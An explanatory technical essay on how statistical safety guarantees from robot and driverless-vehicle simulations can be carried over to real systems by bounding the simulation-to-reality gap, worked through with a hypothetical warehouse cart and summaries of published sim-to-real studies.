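# Bounding the simulation-to-reality gap so that statistical guarantees carry over from simulation

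## What a simulated success rate proves about the real system

Engineers who build robots and driverless vehicles do much of their testing in simulation, where they can run thousands of trials overnight without anyone getting hurt in a collision. These trials usually produce a success rate, which measures performance only under the simulator's assumptions. For example, a simulated floor has whatever friction someone entered, and a simulated camera has a clean lens unless a programmer added dirt. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between what a simulator produces and what the real system produces under matched conditions. A *transferred guarantee* is a probability bound on real behaviour, derived from simulated runs and a bound on that gap.

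A simulator can be useful for comparing controllers even if its success rates are inaccurate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025) cites growing evidence that simulated and real performance correlate across tasks and environments, but concludes that the gap between them rules out rigorous inference about real outcomes from simulation alone. For example, a simulator may rank ten controllers in the right order but put every success rate ten percentage points too high. It would still identify the best controller, but a safety claim based on its success rates would overstate how often that controller succeeds in reality.

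### A cart, a contract and a distribution

Suppose a manufacturer builds a driverless warehouse cart that must stay at least 0.5 m from people. One run is a single delivery from loading bay to shelf, lasting at most five minutes. Runs need a time limit because any cart that drives long enough will eventually come too close to somebody.

A *contract* is a promise that if stated assumptions about inputs hold, a component or system meets a stated requirement with at least a stated probability. The cart's contract might be that if the floor is dry and level, the load weighs no more than 300 kg and nobody moves faster than 2 m/s, then a run keeps at least 0.5 m from every person with probability at least 99.9%. The contract doesn't cover a spilled drink or a running child, so the warehouse is responsible for keeping such events rare. Similarly, the guarantee for an indoor robot's safety module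 in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) holds as long as the safety sensors are properly calibrated.

The probability is per run, which makes it easy to misjudge. At 200 deliveries a day, a 0.1% failure rate means one breach every five days on average.

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a run came to the limit, so it helps to record that as well. The *robustness value* measures by how much a run meets (positive) or misses (negative) a requirement. For the cart, it is the smallest distance to any person during the run, minus 0.5 m. A closest approach of 0.62 m gives a robustness value of +0.12 m, and one of 0.45 m gives −0.05 m. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) compute such values for requirements written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay clear of the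 obstacle" or "eventually reach the goal". If the distances in two runs never differ by more than 0.1 m at the same moment, their robustness values cannot differ by more than 0.1 m either.

The *operating distribution* is the distribution of conditions (places, people, lighting, loads) that the real system will meet. The 99.9% is an average over this distribution, so the cart can achieve it and still fail often in rare conditions. For example, suppose 1% of deliveries pass a blind corner, and the cart fails on a tenth of those but never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is exactly 0.1%, so it meets the contract even though people who work at that corner are exposed to a 10% failure rate.

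Simulated tests rarely sample from the operating distribution. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) uses random layouts of obstacles and goals on a grid. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) uses starting states drawn uniformly from an ellipsoid. Uniform sampling is a sensible way to explore a region, but the resulting probability refers to uniform draws from that region, and real warehouses do not produce blind corners and heavy loads uniformly.

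### Three thousand runs without a failure

Suppose a simulated run fails with probability p, and the manufacturer makes n independent runs with the same cart software and with conditions drawn from the same distribution. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)^n. If p were above 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 runs without a failure would be below 0.999^3000, which is about 0.05. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, the manufacturer can state with 95% confidence that the simulated success probability is at least 99.9%.

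The *confidence level* is how often the bounding procedure gives a true bound over repeated data collection. Here the 99.9% is a bound on the probability that a delivery succeeds, while the 95% is the confidence level and applies to whole test campaigns of 3,000 deliveries each. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of clean runs needed from 2,995 to 4,603. Raising the success probability takes many more, because each added nine multiplies the number of runs by ten. Claiming 99.99% instead of 99.9% at 95% confidence therefore takes almost 30,000 clean runs.

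The same arithmetic explains why hardware tests alone are seldom enough. According to Badithela and colleagues, most research studies report success rates from a small number of real trials, such as 20 to 40. If 30 trials produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 9.5%. To support 99.9% with hardware tests alone, the cart's manufacturer would have to run about 3,000 deliveries among real people without a breach.

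The zero-failure test can also fail a cart that meets the contract. A simulated cart with a failure rate of 0.05%, half what the contract allows, completes 3,000 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. With one failure in 3,000 runs, the bound rises to roughly 0.16%. A manufacturer who wants to allow for one failure and still establish a bound of 0.1% needs to plan for about 4,750 runs from the start, because extending the test after seeing a failure would invalidate the confidence level.

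Retesting after repairs needs similar care. Curcio and colleagues train neural controllers and check them by statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of a violation from many random simulations. If the check ends without a counterexample, the violation probability is at most 1% with 99% confidence. The plain formula would require 459 clean runs for this guarantee. When a check fails, they add the failing cases to the training set, retrain, and start the check again from zero, and they claim the guarantee only for the controller that passes. Starting over is correct, but each new check gives a bad controller another chance to pass by luck. If a team tested twenty versions of the cart in turn, each with a failure rate just above 0.1%, the chance that at least one would pass the 3,000-run test would be about 64%. Teams that expect many attempts can divide the permitted 5%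 error probability among them in advance.

### Why more runs do not close the gap

After 3,000 runs, the simulated failure rate may still be somewhat higher than the sample suggests. More runs reduce this sampling error, towards zero if the budget allows, but they don't reduce the simulation-to-reality gap. Even after a billion runs, when the manufacturer would know the simulator's failure rate to many decimal places, it would have learned nothing about the friction of the real floor.

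Experiments give some idea of how much the gap can matter. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* reports that its indoor robot succeeded less often in a real building than in simulation, and attributes the drop to shifts such as sensor noise and drift in the robot's estimate of its own position. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) tested a controller for a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot. The controller's design allowed for a gap between the equations of motion and a simulator, but assumed that the simulator was deterministic. When they ran the controller 1,000 times from one starting point in a simulator with random noise, 44 runs ended in collisions. The test used no hardware, so this 4.4% collision rate reflects only the gap between the deterministic and noisy simulators. Moving from the noisy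 simulator to a real robot would add a further gap.

Curcio and colleagues report a case that bears more directly on zero-failure certificates. Their training proceeds in stages, and a controller moves to a larger set of starting states only after it has passed the check on the current one. They compared controllers from the first stage, all of which had passed, with controllers from the last stage. One of the two first-stage controllers for a cart that balances a pole failed to stabilise it. Neither first-stage controller for a quadrotor drone completed its course in a more detailed simulator. These failures do not contradict the certificates, which covered a small region of starting states under one simulator's physics. The tests may have involved states outside that region or different physics. The last-stage controllers did better, including on real hardware, and the paper proposes the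 size of the verified region as an indicator of readiness for deployment. Two systems are weak evidence for this proposal, and a region's size does not give a failure probability for the real system. The paper lists tighter links between statistical verification and real-world guarantees as future work.

### The total variation inequality

A simple inequality shows what a simulated rate is worth once something is known about the gap. Let S be the distribution of runs that the simulator produces and R the distribution of runs that the real cart produces in the warehouse. The *total variation distance* between R and S is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event. "The robustness value is negative" is one such event. The real and simulated probabilities of that event therefore cannot differ by more than the distance, and so:

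real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + total variation distance

Suppose the simulator is very good and the distance is only 0.02. The real failure probability is then at most 0.1% + 2% = 2.1%, which is 21 times the figure in the contract. Ten times as many clean runs would lower the simulated term to 0.01% and the total to 2.01%. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the distance, which simulation cannot reduce. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, meet the same limit when computing regions that should contain the real system's path with a chosen probability. Their method has no feasible solution when the allowed failure rate is no larger than the total variation distance.

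If the distance between the simulator and the real system is itself an estimate, the overall guarantee must also account for that estimate's confidence level. Two bounds that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with at least 90% confidence, because the chance that either fails is at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

The inequality is pessimistic because it allows for the whole difference between R and S to consist of failures. For example, if the real floor has a wet patch on 2% of deliveries, the simulator has none, and the cart always slides too close to someone there, the real failure rate rises by two percentage points. Now suppose the 2% are instead deliveries under a flickering lamp, and the cart steers by lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and is unaffected by the lamp. The distance between R and S is still 0.02, but the failure rate does not change.

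The bound can become useless. Suppose a simulated cart always drives exactly one centimetre to the left of the real one, with everything else the same and nothing random. No simulated path ever coincides with a real one, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, although a centimetre hardly affects safety. Qin and colleagues prove the general point with two systems whose outputs differ by a small constant but whose Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of difference between distributions, is infinite. They also give the reverse case, two systems with identical distributions whose individual runs lie far apart, and conclude that divergences are the wrong way to compare systems of this kind. Only the first case is a problem for the cart's contract, because identical real and simulated distributions would give identical failure rates, however much individual runs differed.

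One remedy is to compare the distributions of robustness values instead of the distributions of whole runs. The inequality holds for any quantity that determines whether a run failed, as the robustness value does. The distance between the two distributions of robustness values is never larger than the distance between the distributions of whole runs, and it is often much smaller. But if the comparison keeps only pass or fail, the total variation distance is the difference between the real and simulated failure rates, and the manufacturer again needs thousands of real runs to measure it.

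Machine learning theory has similar inequalities. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes classical results that bound a classifier's error on new data by its error on the old data, plus a divergence between the two sets of inputs, plus a further term. The further term is needed because the right answers can change even when the inputs look the same. The cart's inequality doesn't need it because R and S are distributions of whole runs, including outcomes. If the manufacturer compared only conditions (the same aisles, loads and number of people) and left out how the real cart responds to them, the bound would need the further term again, and the comparison would not measure it.

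### Bounding the next error

Most methods for measuring the gap start from a list of errors. An error is the difference between the real and simulated values of one quantity, such as the closest distance to a person. It typically comes from a paired test, which consists of one real run and one simulated run set up to reproduce the same conditions. If the cart's closest distance to a person was 0.80 m in simulation and 0.68 m in reality, the error is 0.12 m. Given n such errors, there are two standard ways to estimate how large the next one might be.

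One way to bound the error is to use the largest of the n errors observed so far. With confidence 1 − (1 − e)^n, the next error exceeds that maximum with probability at most e. To see why, consider the level that errors exceed with probability e. The largest of n errors lies below that level only if all n do, which has probability (1 − e)^n. Akella and colleagues apply this rule to the difference between where a simple model predicts a robot will be after one time step and where the robot actually is. For the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a remotely accessible laboratory at Georgia Tech, they used 600 observed errors, enough to cover at least 99.5% of further errors at 95% confidence. For a four-legged robot they collected 100, enough to cover at least 97% at the same confidence. They also apply the formula to simulated runs, where the smallest safety value in 300 runs is a lower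 bound for at least 99% of further runs, again at 95% confidence.

Tests with 2,400 Robotarium observations confirmed that the bound lay above the 99.5th percentile of the errors. The finished controllers completed 40 real runs on the Robotarium and 10 on the four-legged robot without a failure. Taken alone, those hardware runs put upper bounds of about 7% and 26% on the real failure rates, so they are consistent with the much stronger simulated figures but cannot confirm them.

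Another way to bound the next error is *conformal prediction*, which uses a ranked value of past errors and assumes that past and next errors are exchangeable (their order carries no information). The method sorts the n past errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ceil((n + 1)(1 − d)), where ceil rounds up to a whole number. The next error exceeds that value with probability at most d, because it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 errors and d = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the position is above n, there is no finite bound, so d = 0.1% requires at least 999 errors. Using the largest past error as the bound requires 2,995 errors to show with 95% confidence that the next error exceeds it with probability at most 0.1%.

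The conformal rule proves something weaker, because its 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors (calibration sets) that the manufacturer might have collected. For independent errors without ties, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the exact distribution of the true probability that the next error exceeds the bound. When the bound is the 95th smallest of 99 errors, this probability has a mean of 5% but is higher than 5% in about 45% of calibration sets. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes the general point that a guarantee on the average does not ensure that coverage for one calibration set will be near the nominal level.

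Calafiore's formula also converts one kind of statement into the other, as the following figures for 99 errors show.

| Error taken as the bound | Chance of exceeding it, averaged over calibration sets | Confidence that this chance is at most 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 95th of 99 | 5% | about 56% |
| 98th of 99 | 2% | about 96% |
| 99th of 99 (the largest) | 1% | about 99.4% |

So the two rules are settings of a single procedure, and *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) proves the link in both directions. The choice between them depends on who relies on the number. A manufacturer with carts in 500 warehouses, each with its own calibration set, may care about the average over all of them. A single warehouse has only one calibration set, so it needs the statement with a confidence level. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*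 (2024) gives that statement with two probabilities, one over the draw of the calibration data and one over the next case. A safety claim that gives only one of these probabilities is either incomplete or an average over calibration sets.

Neither rule can be relied on when conditions change. Errors from a dry June can't be used to predict errors in a wet November, no matter how many are collected. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the exact distribution behind the table need not hold when conditions change or the errors depend on one another.

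### Ways to account for the gap

Once the manufacturer has a bound on the errors, it can make the simulation harder than reality is likely to be. Akella and colleagues add a random disturbance, as large as the error bound allows, to every simulated step and test the controller against that. Sangeerth and colleagues let the size of the allowance vary with the robot's state and the command it receives. The manufacturer can also leave the model unchanged and require a larger safety margin in simulation. Suppose the simulated cart keeps a distance of at least 0.7 m with probability 99.9%, and the distances in paired simulated and real runs differ by at most 0.2 m at every moment with probability 99%. A theorem of Qin and colleagues then implies that the real cart keeps at least 0.5 m with probability at least 98.9%. Subtracting 0.2 m from the distance accounts for errors within the bound, and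 subtracting 1 percentage point from the probability accounts for runs with larger errors.

A second approach does not assume that the simulator's distribution matches the real system's. Hashemi and colleagues seek a guarantee that holds for every distribution within a chosen distance of the simulator's. This covers changes that nobody has modelled individually. The result depends heavily on the distance, which their method requires the user to supply.

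Another approach corrects the estimate with real trials, without a separate bound on the gap. Badithela and colleagues run many simulations, repeat a small random share of the cases on the real robot, and shift the simulated average by the average difference between the paired real and simulated results. This technique is called prediction-powered inference. The resulting confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is poor, but then it is no narrower than one from real trials alone. In their experiments with robot arms, the method reduced the number of hardware trials needed by 20 to 25%. With a 25% reduction, the cart's manufacturer would still need about 2,250 of the 3,000 real deliveries.

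## Choosing what to compare and running paired tests

All of these methods need data on how real and simulated behaviour differ, and the manufacturer has to decide which quantity to compare. During a delivery, the cart's lidar and camera produce raw data, a detector turns the data into positions of people, and a controller chooses a command that moves the cart a few centimetres. After a few thousand of these steps, the run is over and is scored by its closest distance and whether it passed or failed. Engineers can compare simulation with reality at any of these stages.

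### Levels of comparison

| Level | Quantity to compare for the cart | Where a bound still applies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Lidar scans and camera images of one scene | To any software that reads the same sensors | Rebuilding scenes in fine detail |
| Component output | The detector's estimate of the distance to a person | With any controller that uses that detector | Surveying where people really stood, and starting again when the detector changes |
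| One time step | Position 0.1 s after a known state and command | With any controller that keeps to the tested states and commands | Precise tracking, and working out how errors build up over a run |
| Whole run | Paths of the cart and the people during a delivery | For any requirement on those paths, with one controller | One real delivery for each error |
| Pass or fail | Whether the cart kept 0.5 m away | For one requirement and one controller | Thousands of real deliveries when failures are rare |

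Single steps are the easiest data to collect. At ten steps a second, one five-minute delivery contains 3,000 of them, although neighbouring steps are too alike to count as independent. It is harder to infer the error over a whole run from the errors at single steps, because small errors can add up. If the simulator adds 1 mm of leftward error at every step and nothing corrects it, the simulated cart is 3 m off by the end of the delivery. A controller that steers back to its route removes most of this drift, but the manufacturer has to show how much it removes.

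Comparing whole runs is more demanding, but the result can serve several requirements. Suppose the warehouse later asks the cart to keep 1 m away from fire doors as well. With a bound on the distance between real and simulated paths, the manufacturer can check the new rule in simulation, without new real deliveries. If it recorded only whether the cart kept 0.5 m from people, it has to run new real deliveries to check the rule.

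Pass-or-fail data can also hide differences in behaviour. Qin and colleagues discuss an earlier definition under which two systems match if they meet a requirement with nearly the same probability. They object that this definition depends on the task and that two systems can match by it while behaving completely differently. *X2Real* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot arms, contains a mild example. A policy (the program that turns sensor readings into actions) put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but the way it did so differed between simulation and reality.

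Two policies that perform similarly in one set of conditions may not do so in another. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies that operated part of an object, with success rates of 85% and 79% under normal lighting. Under severe lighting changes, one succeeded 83% of the time and the other 11%.

The gap is smallest when comparing verdicts, because processing the data, for example by reducing runs to robustness values, cannot increase the total variation distance. The event "the run failed" corresponds to the set of all recordings that lead to a fail, so the distance between recordings is at least the difference in failure probability. It may be larger, because the recordings also allow many other events, and the probability of one of those may differ more. The argument requires the same software and scoring rule in simulation and reality, and the conclusion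 also holds for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For the cart, the distance between real and simulated lidar recordings may be close to 1, because no simulator reproduces the exact pattern of noise, while the failure rates differ by only 0.002.

The one-step gap does not fit into this ordering, because each comparison starts from a known state. Small distances can therefore add up over a run. If the next-state distributions differ by 0.0001 at every step, the distributions of whole 3,000-step runs may differ by as much as 0.3.

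The best level to compare depends mostly on what the manufacturer expects to change. If it updates the controller every week, it should compare single steps, because a bound on whole runs would become invalid with each update. If the software is final but customers keep adding requirements, it should compare whole runs. Pass-or-fail comparisons suit systems whose failures are frequent enough to count, such as a research robot arm that succeeds 60% of the time.

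### Distance between runs and distance between distributions

Qin and colleagues show by counterexample that a divergence between distributions can be infinite even though every pair of runs is close together. It can also be zero when most pairs are far apart, so paired tests can make a perfect simulator look inaccurate.

In their example of zero divergence, both systems draw their output uniformly between 0 and a, independently of each other. The chance that two outputs lie within a small distance ε of each other is 2ε/a − ε²/a². If the real and simulated carts each stop at a random point along the same 2 m stretch of floor, fewer than 10% of pairs would stop within 0.1 m of each other, even though the simulator is perfect. The share would be smaller on a longer stretch.

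If the two carts in this example shared the same random draw, they would always stop at the same point. A run-by-run distance therefore depends on how much randomness the two runs share. Qin and colleagues define two systems as conformant if, under the same random input, the distance between their outputs is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Any randomness the runs do not share increases ε, which weakens the resulting guarantee but does not make it false. For inputs with an unknown distribution, such as deliberate attacks, Qin and colleagues give a stricter definition that uses the largest distance over all possible inputs.

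### A procedure for paired tests

The manufacturer should start by drawing conditions from the operating distribution. It could draw 2,000 deliveries at random from last month's records, noting the aisle, the load, the time of day and the number of people nearby. It can simulate all 2,000 but run only some of them as real tests, and it should choose those at random too, as Badithela and colleagues do. Testers who choose for themselves may avoid the crowded aisles, where the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

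Their experiments show how hard it is to follow this procedure exactly. They used about 120 objects, most of them toy kitchen items, to approximate the distribution of real objects. For the additional simulations they took over 2,100 objects from a public library, after removing those with no counterpart among the real ones. The guarantee assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, which was only roughly true.

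The next step is to rebuild each real condition in the simulator. Badithela and colleagues generated a 3D model of each object from a single photograph, scaled it to the right size, copied over the camera calibration and imported a 3D scan of the background. Small defects can weaken the correlation between simulated and real results, which fell by 23% when Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, deleted 5% of the triangles from their scan of a room. *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which builds simulated scenes from existing robot videos, says it is very difficult to recreate those scenes accurately in the real world.

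The scoring rule has to be final before anyone sees the results, and it should be the same in simulation and in reality. Badithela and colleagues scored real trials in steps of 0.25 but simulated trials in steps of 0.5. A robot that picked up an object but failed to release it properly scored 0.75 in a real trial and 0.5 in a simulated one. Their correction allows for such differences on average, but the differences would mislead a manufacturer who wants to measure the simulator's own error. The rule should also cover interrupted runs. A safety driver stops the cart when a collision looks likely, so excluding interrupted deliveries would remove many of the failures.

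Finally, the pairs should be independent. Ten deliveries down the same aisle past the same worker provide less information about the warehouse than ten in separately drawn conditions. Kadian and colleagues made 405 real runs, but all in one room with three arrangements of obstacles. The manufacturer also needs to keep some pairs away from anyone who adjusts the simulator, because a simulator tuned on a set of pairs will usually match those pairs better than new ones. With 160 real deliveries, the manufacturer could use 40 for tuning, 99 to compute the bound and 21 for a final check.

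### What a pair cannot match

Sensor noise, the exact grip of a wheel and the timing of the software differ between two runs no matter how carefully the manufacturer prepares them. Badithela and colleagues note that repeated real trials from the same starting position can end differently. To reduce the effect, they used the same random seed for the policy in simulated and real trials. They also ran each simulation from 20 starting points within a 2 cm square and averaged the results. Averaging helps for estimating a success rate, but it would be a mistake when bounding the cart's closest distance to a person, because the average hides the unusually close approaches that the bound has to cover.

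Repeated real runs show how much of the measured difference is noise. Suppose the cart's closest distance varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 m when it repeats a delivery under the same conditions. Even with a perfect simulator, which would have the same variation, the paired differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.14 m. If the manufacturer measures 0.15 m, improving the simulator will hardly reduce it.

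People's behavior is harder to match between simulation and a real test than noise is. Testers can set where a worker starts and where he is going, but not whether he stops when he sees the cart. The manufacturer can replace him with a dummy on a rail, which makes the test repeatable but removes the reaction. Otherwise the simulator needs a model of how people react, and its errors become part of the gap.

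One kind of replay sends the commands from a real run to the simulated robot and checks whether it moves the same way. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* to set the stiffness and damping of a simulated robot arm. With the real controller's settings, the simulated arm missed a drink can that the real arm had picked up, but it succeeded with the tuned settings.

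Such a test is open-loop, meaning the robot ignores its sensors. In a closed-loop run, an error in position changes the next camera image, which changes the next command. The controller may correct the error or make it worse, and the replay cannot show which. Recorded people also don't react to the simulated robot. Suppose a worker stepped aside because the real cart braked. If the simulated cart brakes a second later, the recorded worker still steps aside at the same moment, and the simulation misses the near-collision.

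### A test on a real track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took cases from a simulator to a test track in California. A car running Apollo, an open-source driving system, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated and walked on. They simulated 1,294 cases in a digital copy of the track. In each case, the pedestrian waited 7 to 15 seconds before starting, walked 4 to 7 m and then hesitated for 1 to 3 seconds, with all three values drawn uniformly. About 2% of the cases were unsafe, meaning that the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other.

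They then chose seven cases for the track: two unsafe ones, three that were safe but close to unsafe cases, and two that were clearly safe. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. About eight people spent half a day setting up the equipment and another half a day completing around 25 runs.

| Type of case | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe track runs | Closest distances on the track |
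|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1.91 to 2.23 m | 8 | 5 | 1.58 to 6.19 m |
| Marginally safe | 4.05 to 5.85 m | 10 | 1 | 1.94 to 14.38 m |
| Clearly safe | 5.45 to 5.95 m | 5 | 0 | 2.79 to 9.00 m |

Five of the eight runs (62.5%) from cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy, and 93.3% of the runs from safe cases were safe. These results are good evidence that simulation can find cases worth testing. They don't estimate how often the simulator is right, because the researchers selected the cases and left out, for instance, one group of simulated failures that the track equipment could not easily reproduce. Even if the eight runs had been a random and independent sample, a 95% confidence interval for the share of failures reproduced would run from about 24% to 91%.

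The selection also means we can't calculate a real failure rate from these results. Applying the track percentages to all 1,294 simulated cases would give a rate of nearly 8%, four times the simulated rate. Most of that figure would come from the one unsafe run of a marginal case, and marginal cases were heavily over-represented on the track.

The distances are more informative than the verdicts. In 17 of the 23 track runs, the real car stayed further from the pedestrian than the simulated one had, so the simulator was usually too pessimistic. But it was far too optimistic in the worst case, a marginal one where the simulated car kept 5.85 m away and the real car came within 1.94 m. An average error would have hidden this. The results also show why the scoring rule has to be set before the tests. One of the five reproduced failures had a closest distance of 2.44 m, so a threshold of 2.4 m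 would have reduced the count to four.

Fremont and colleagues list several possible causes of the mismatch. GPS errors may have changed where the car started. The simulator modelled the physics incompletely, and its lidar data were less dense than real data. Apollo also ran on different computers in the car and in the simulation, which affected its timing. Finally, the dummy's platform could not start automatically, so someone had to start it by hand when a countdown ended.

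To separate errors in the test set-up from errors in the simulator, they took four track runs with accurate GPS records, measured what the pedestrian dummy had done, and re-simulated each run five times with those values. They compared the paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths and counts a one-second shift the same as a one-metre shift. The real and simulated paths were still 5 to 11 units apart on average. Repeated simulations of the same case were 1 to 4 units apart. The simulator itself was deterministic, so some of the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

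Apollo's planning may explain part of that sensitivity. The researchers attributed four of the six unsafe track runs to planning failures, most commonly the software alternating between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking him. A small difference in timing could easily decide which it chose at the critical moment. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

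### Studies of rankings

Other researchers have asked the easier question of whether a policy that beats another in simulation also does so in reality. Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies on a small wheeled robot in a real room and in a simulation built from a scan of that room. They measured agreement between the two sets of results with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the results lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when there is no linear relationship.

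With the settings of a 2019 navigation competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the policies succeeded close to 100% of the time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along any wall it hit, while the real robot stopped. The policies had learned to cut corners by sliding. Replaying commands from real runs that avoided the walls would not have revealed the problem.

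The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of noise in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. They chose it using the same real runs on which they reported the improvement, so 0.844 is probably too high an estimate for new policies or rooms. The improvement itself is believable because they had found and removed a specific fault. But real robots' movements are noisy, so the settings with the highest correlation were not the most realistic. The researchers suggest that their noise model may have been wrong.

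Simulated success rates can be much too high even when they correlate strongly with real ones or rank the controllers correctly. The following invented figures describe five prototype controllers for the cart on a difficult route.

| Controller | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 49% | 19 points |
| B | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| C | 50% | 68% | 18 points |
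| D | 60% | 73% | 13 points |
| E | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

The correlation is 0.95 and the simulator ranks all five controllers correctly, but its success rates are 20 points too high on average. If the manufacturer required a success rate of 90%, controller E would meet the requirement in simulation but succeed only 70% of the time in reality. Subtracting 20 points from every simulated rate would remove the average error without changing the correlation.

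Li and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments for robot arms. They aimed to preserve the relative performance of policies, not to reproduce real behaviour exactly. In their main comparison of six policies, the average correlation was 0.924. They also introduced a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. Misranking two nearly equal policies therefore adds little to the score. The invented simulator above would have a perfect score of 0.

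Their own experiments show that the ranking score can be a poor guide to absolute success rates. They tested three policies on opening and closing drawers, using seven versions of the simulator's graphics. Five versions had the same rank violation, 0.087, but the gap between real and simulated success rates ranged from 20 to 33 points. Even the best version had a gap of almost 14 points. In other tests, changing an object's mass or the friction in the simulator shifted success rates by up to 15%, but the rankings remained reliable.

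Many successors from 2025 and 2026 replace the physics simulator with a learned video model, which predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used 80 matched combinations of scene and instruction and ranked eight versions of a policy accurately. *RoboWorld* (2026) started its video model from the same initial conditions as a leaderboard of real-robot tests and reports a correlation of 0.989 across eight policies. Others still use a physics simulator. *PolaRiS* (2025) built six matched pairs of real and simulated environments and ran each policy 20 times in every real one. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 with 752 real picking trials, but it took the real results from other evaluations, so its scenes were not paired.

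Some of these studies also checked whether the success rates agreed. In *WorldComposer* (2026), the points lay close to the line where real and simulated rates are equal, with a correlation of 0.91. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found a strong correlation but slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, measures this difference separately as the mean bias error, the average of the simulated rate minus the real rate. For the invented controllers, it would be 20 points. Anyone using simulated success rates in a safety argument should look for this figure before the correlation.

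High correlations do not always hold when the tasks change. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators using five policies that follow written instructions, nine tasks and 1,115 real runs. SIMPLER's average correlation was 0.402, far below the 0.924 in the original study, which used different policies and tasks. Another simulator, VLA-Arena, reached 0.987 when the researchers changed the wording of the instructions but only 0.241 when they changed the appearance of the scene. With five policies, these figures are very uncertain. Under the usual normal approximation, an observed correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.99. *X2Real* reports 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 for all tasks.

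These results have a further limitation for the cart's manufacturer, which has only one controller to certify. It needs to know whether the simulator predicts which deliveries that controller will fail, and a correlation across policies doesn't show this. Badithela and colleagues measured the correlation across test conditions for one policy at a time. It was 0.72 for a policy trained on a single task. For a more general policy it was 0.59 with four starting positions, but about −0.05 without the most difficult one. The simulation apparently reproduced the greater difficulty of that one position, but was almost no use for predicting results at the other three.

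## Carrying over a contract on a camera or lidar component

The cart locates people with a detector, a neural network that turns camera images and lidar scans into positions. If the detector is more accurate on rendered images than on real ones, deliveries will look safer in simulation than they are, no matter how well the simulator models wheels and floors. The manufacturer can test the detector separately, but then has to work out what the result means for a moving cart.

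### The detector's contract

Engineers call a contract for such a component a perception contract. The cart's contract might require that if a person is within 10 m and the lighting is on an agreed list, the detector estimates the distance to that person to within 0.2 m with probability at least 99%. The probability refers to one frame (a camera image or a lidar scan) drawn at random from all frames that meet the assumptions. A frame in which the detector misses the person has to count as a failure, because otherwise a detector could meet the contract by reporting only the easy cases.

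*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies such contracts to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates. The contract is both a specification for testing the neural networks and a premise in a proof that the whole system is safe. The analysis can also find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as low sun. The cart's list of lighting conditions might therefore include ceiling lamps and daylight from roof windows but exclude low sun through an open loading door.

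The proof assumes that the component satisfies its contract, which researchers can test but not prove. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses recorded inputs and outputs as evidence for the contract, because real perception software and its dependence on its surroundings are complex. If the recordings come from a renderer, they support the contract only for rendered frames.

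### Why rendered frames are easier

A rendered warehouse usually has cleaner surfaces and more even light than a real one. A simulated camera may always have the right exposure, while a real one needs a moment to adjust when the cart leaves a bright loading bay for a dark aisle. Motion blur is worst in turns. Suppose the camera's images are 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and cover 90° from side to side. If the cart turns at 60° per second and each exposure lasts 10 ms, the image shifts by about 10 pixels per exposure. A person 10 m away is about 48 pixels wide, so the blur is about a fifth of the person's width.

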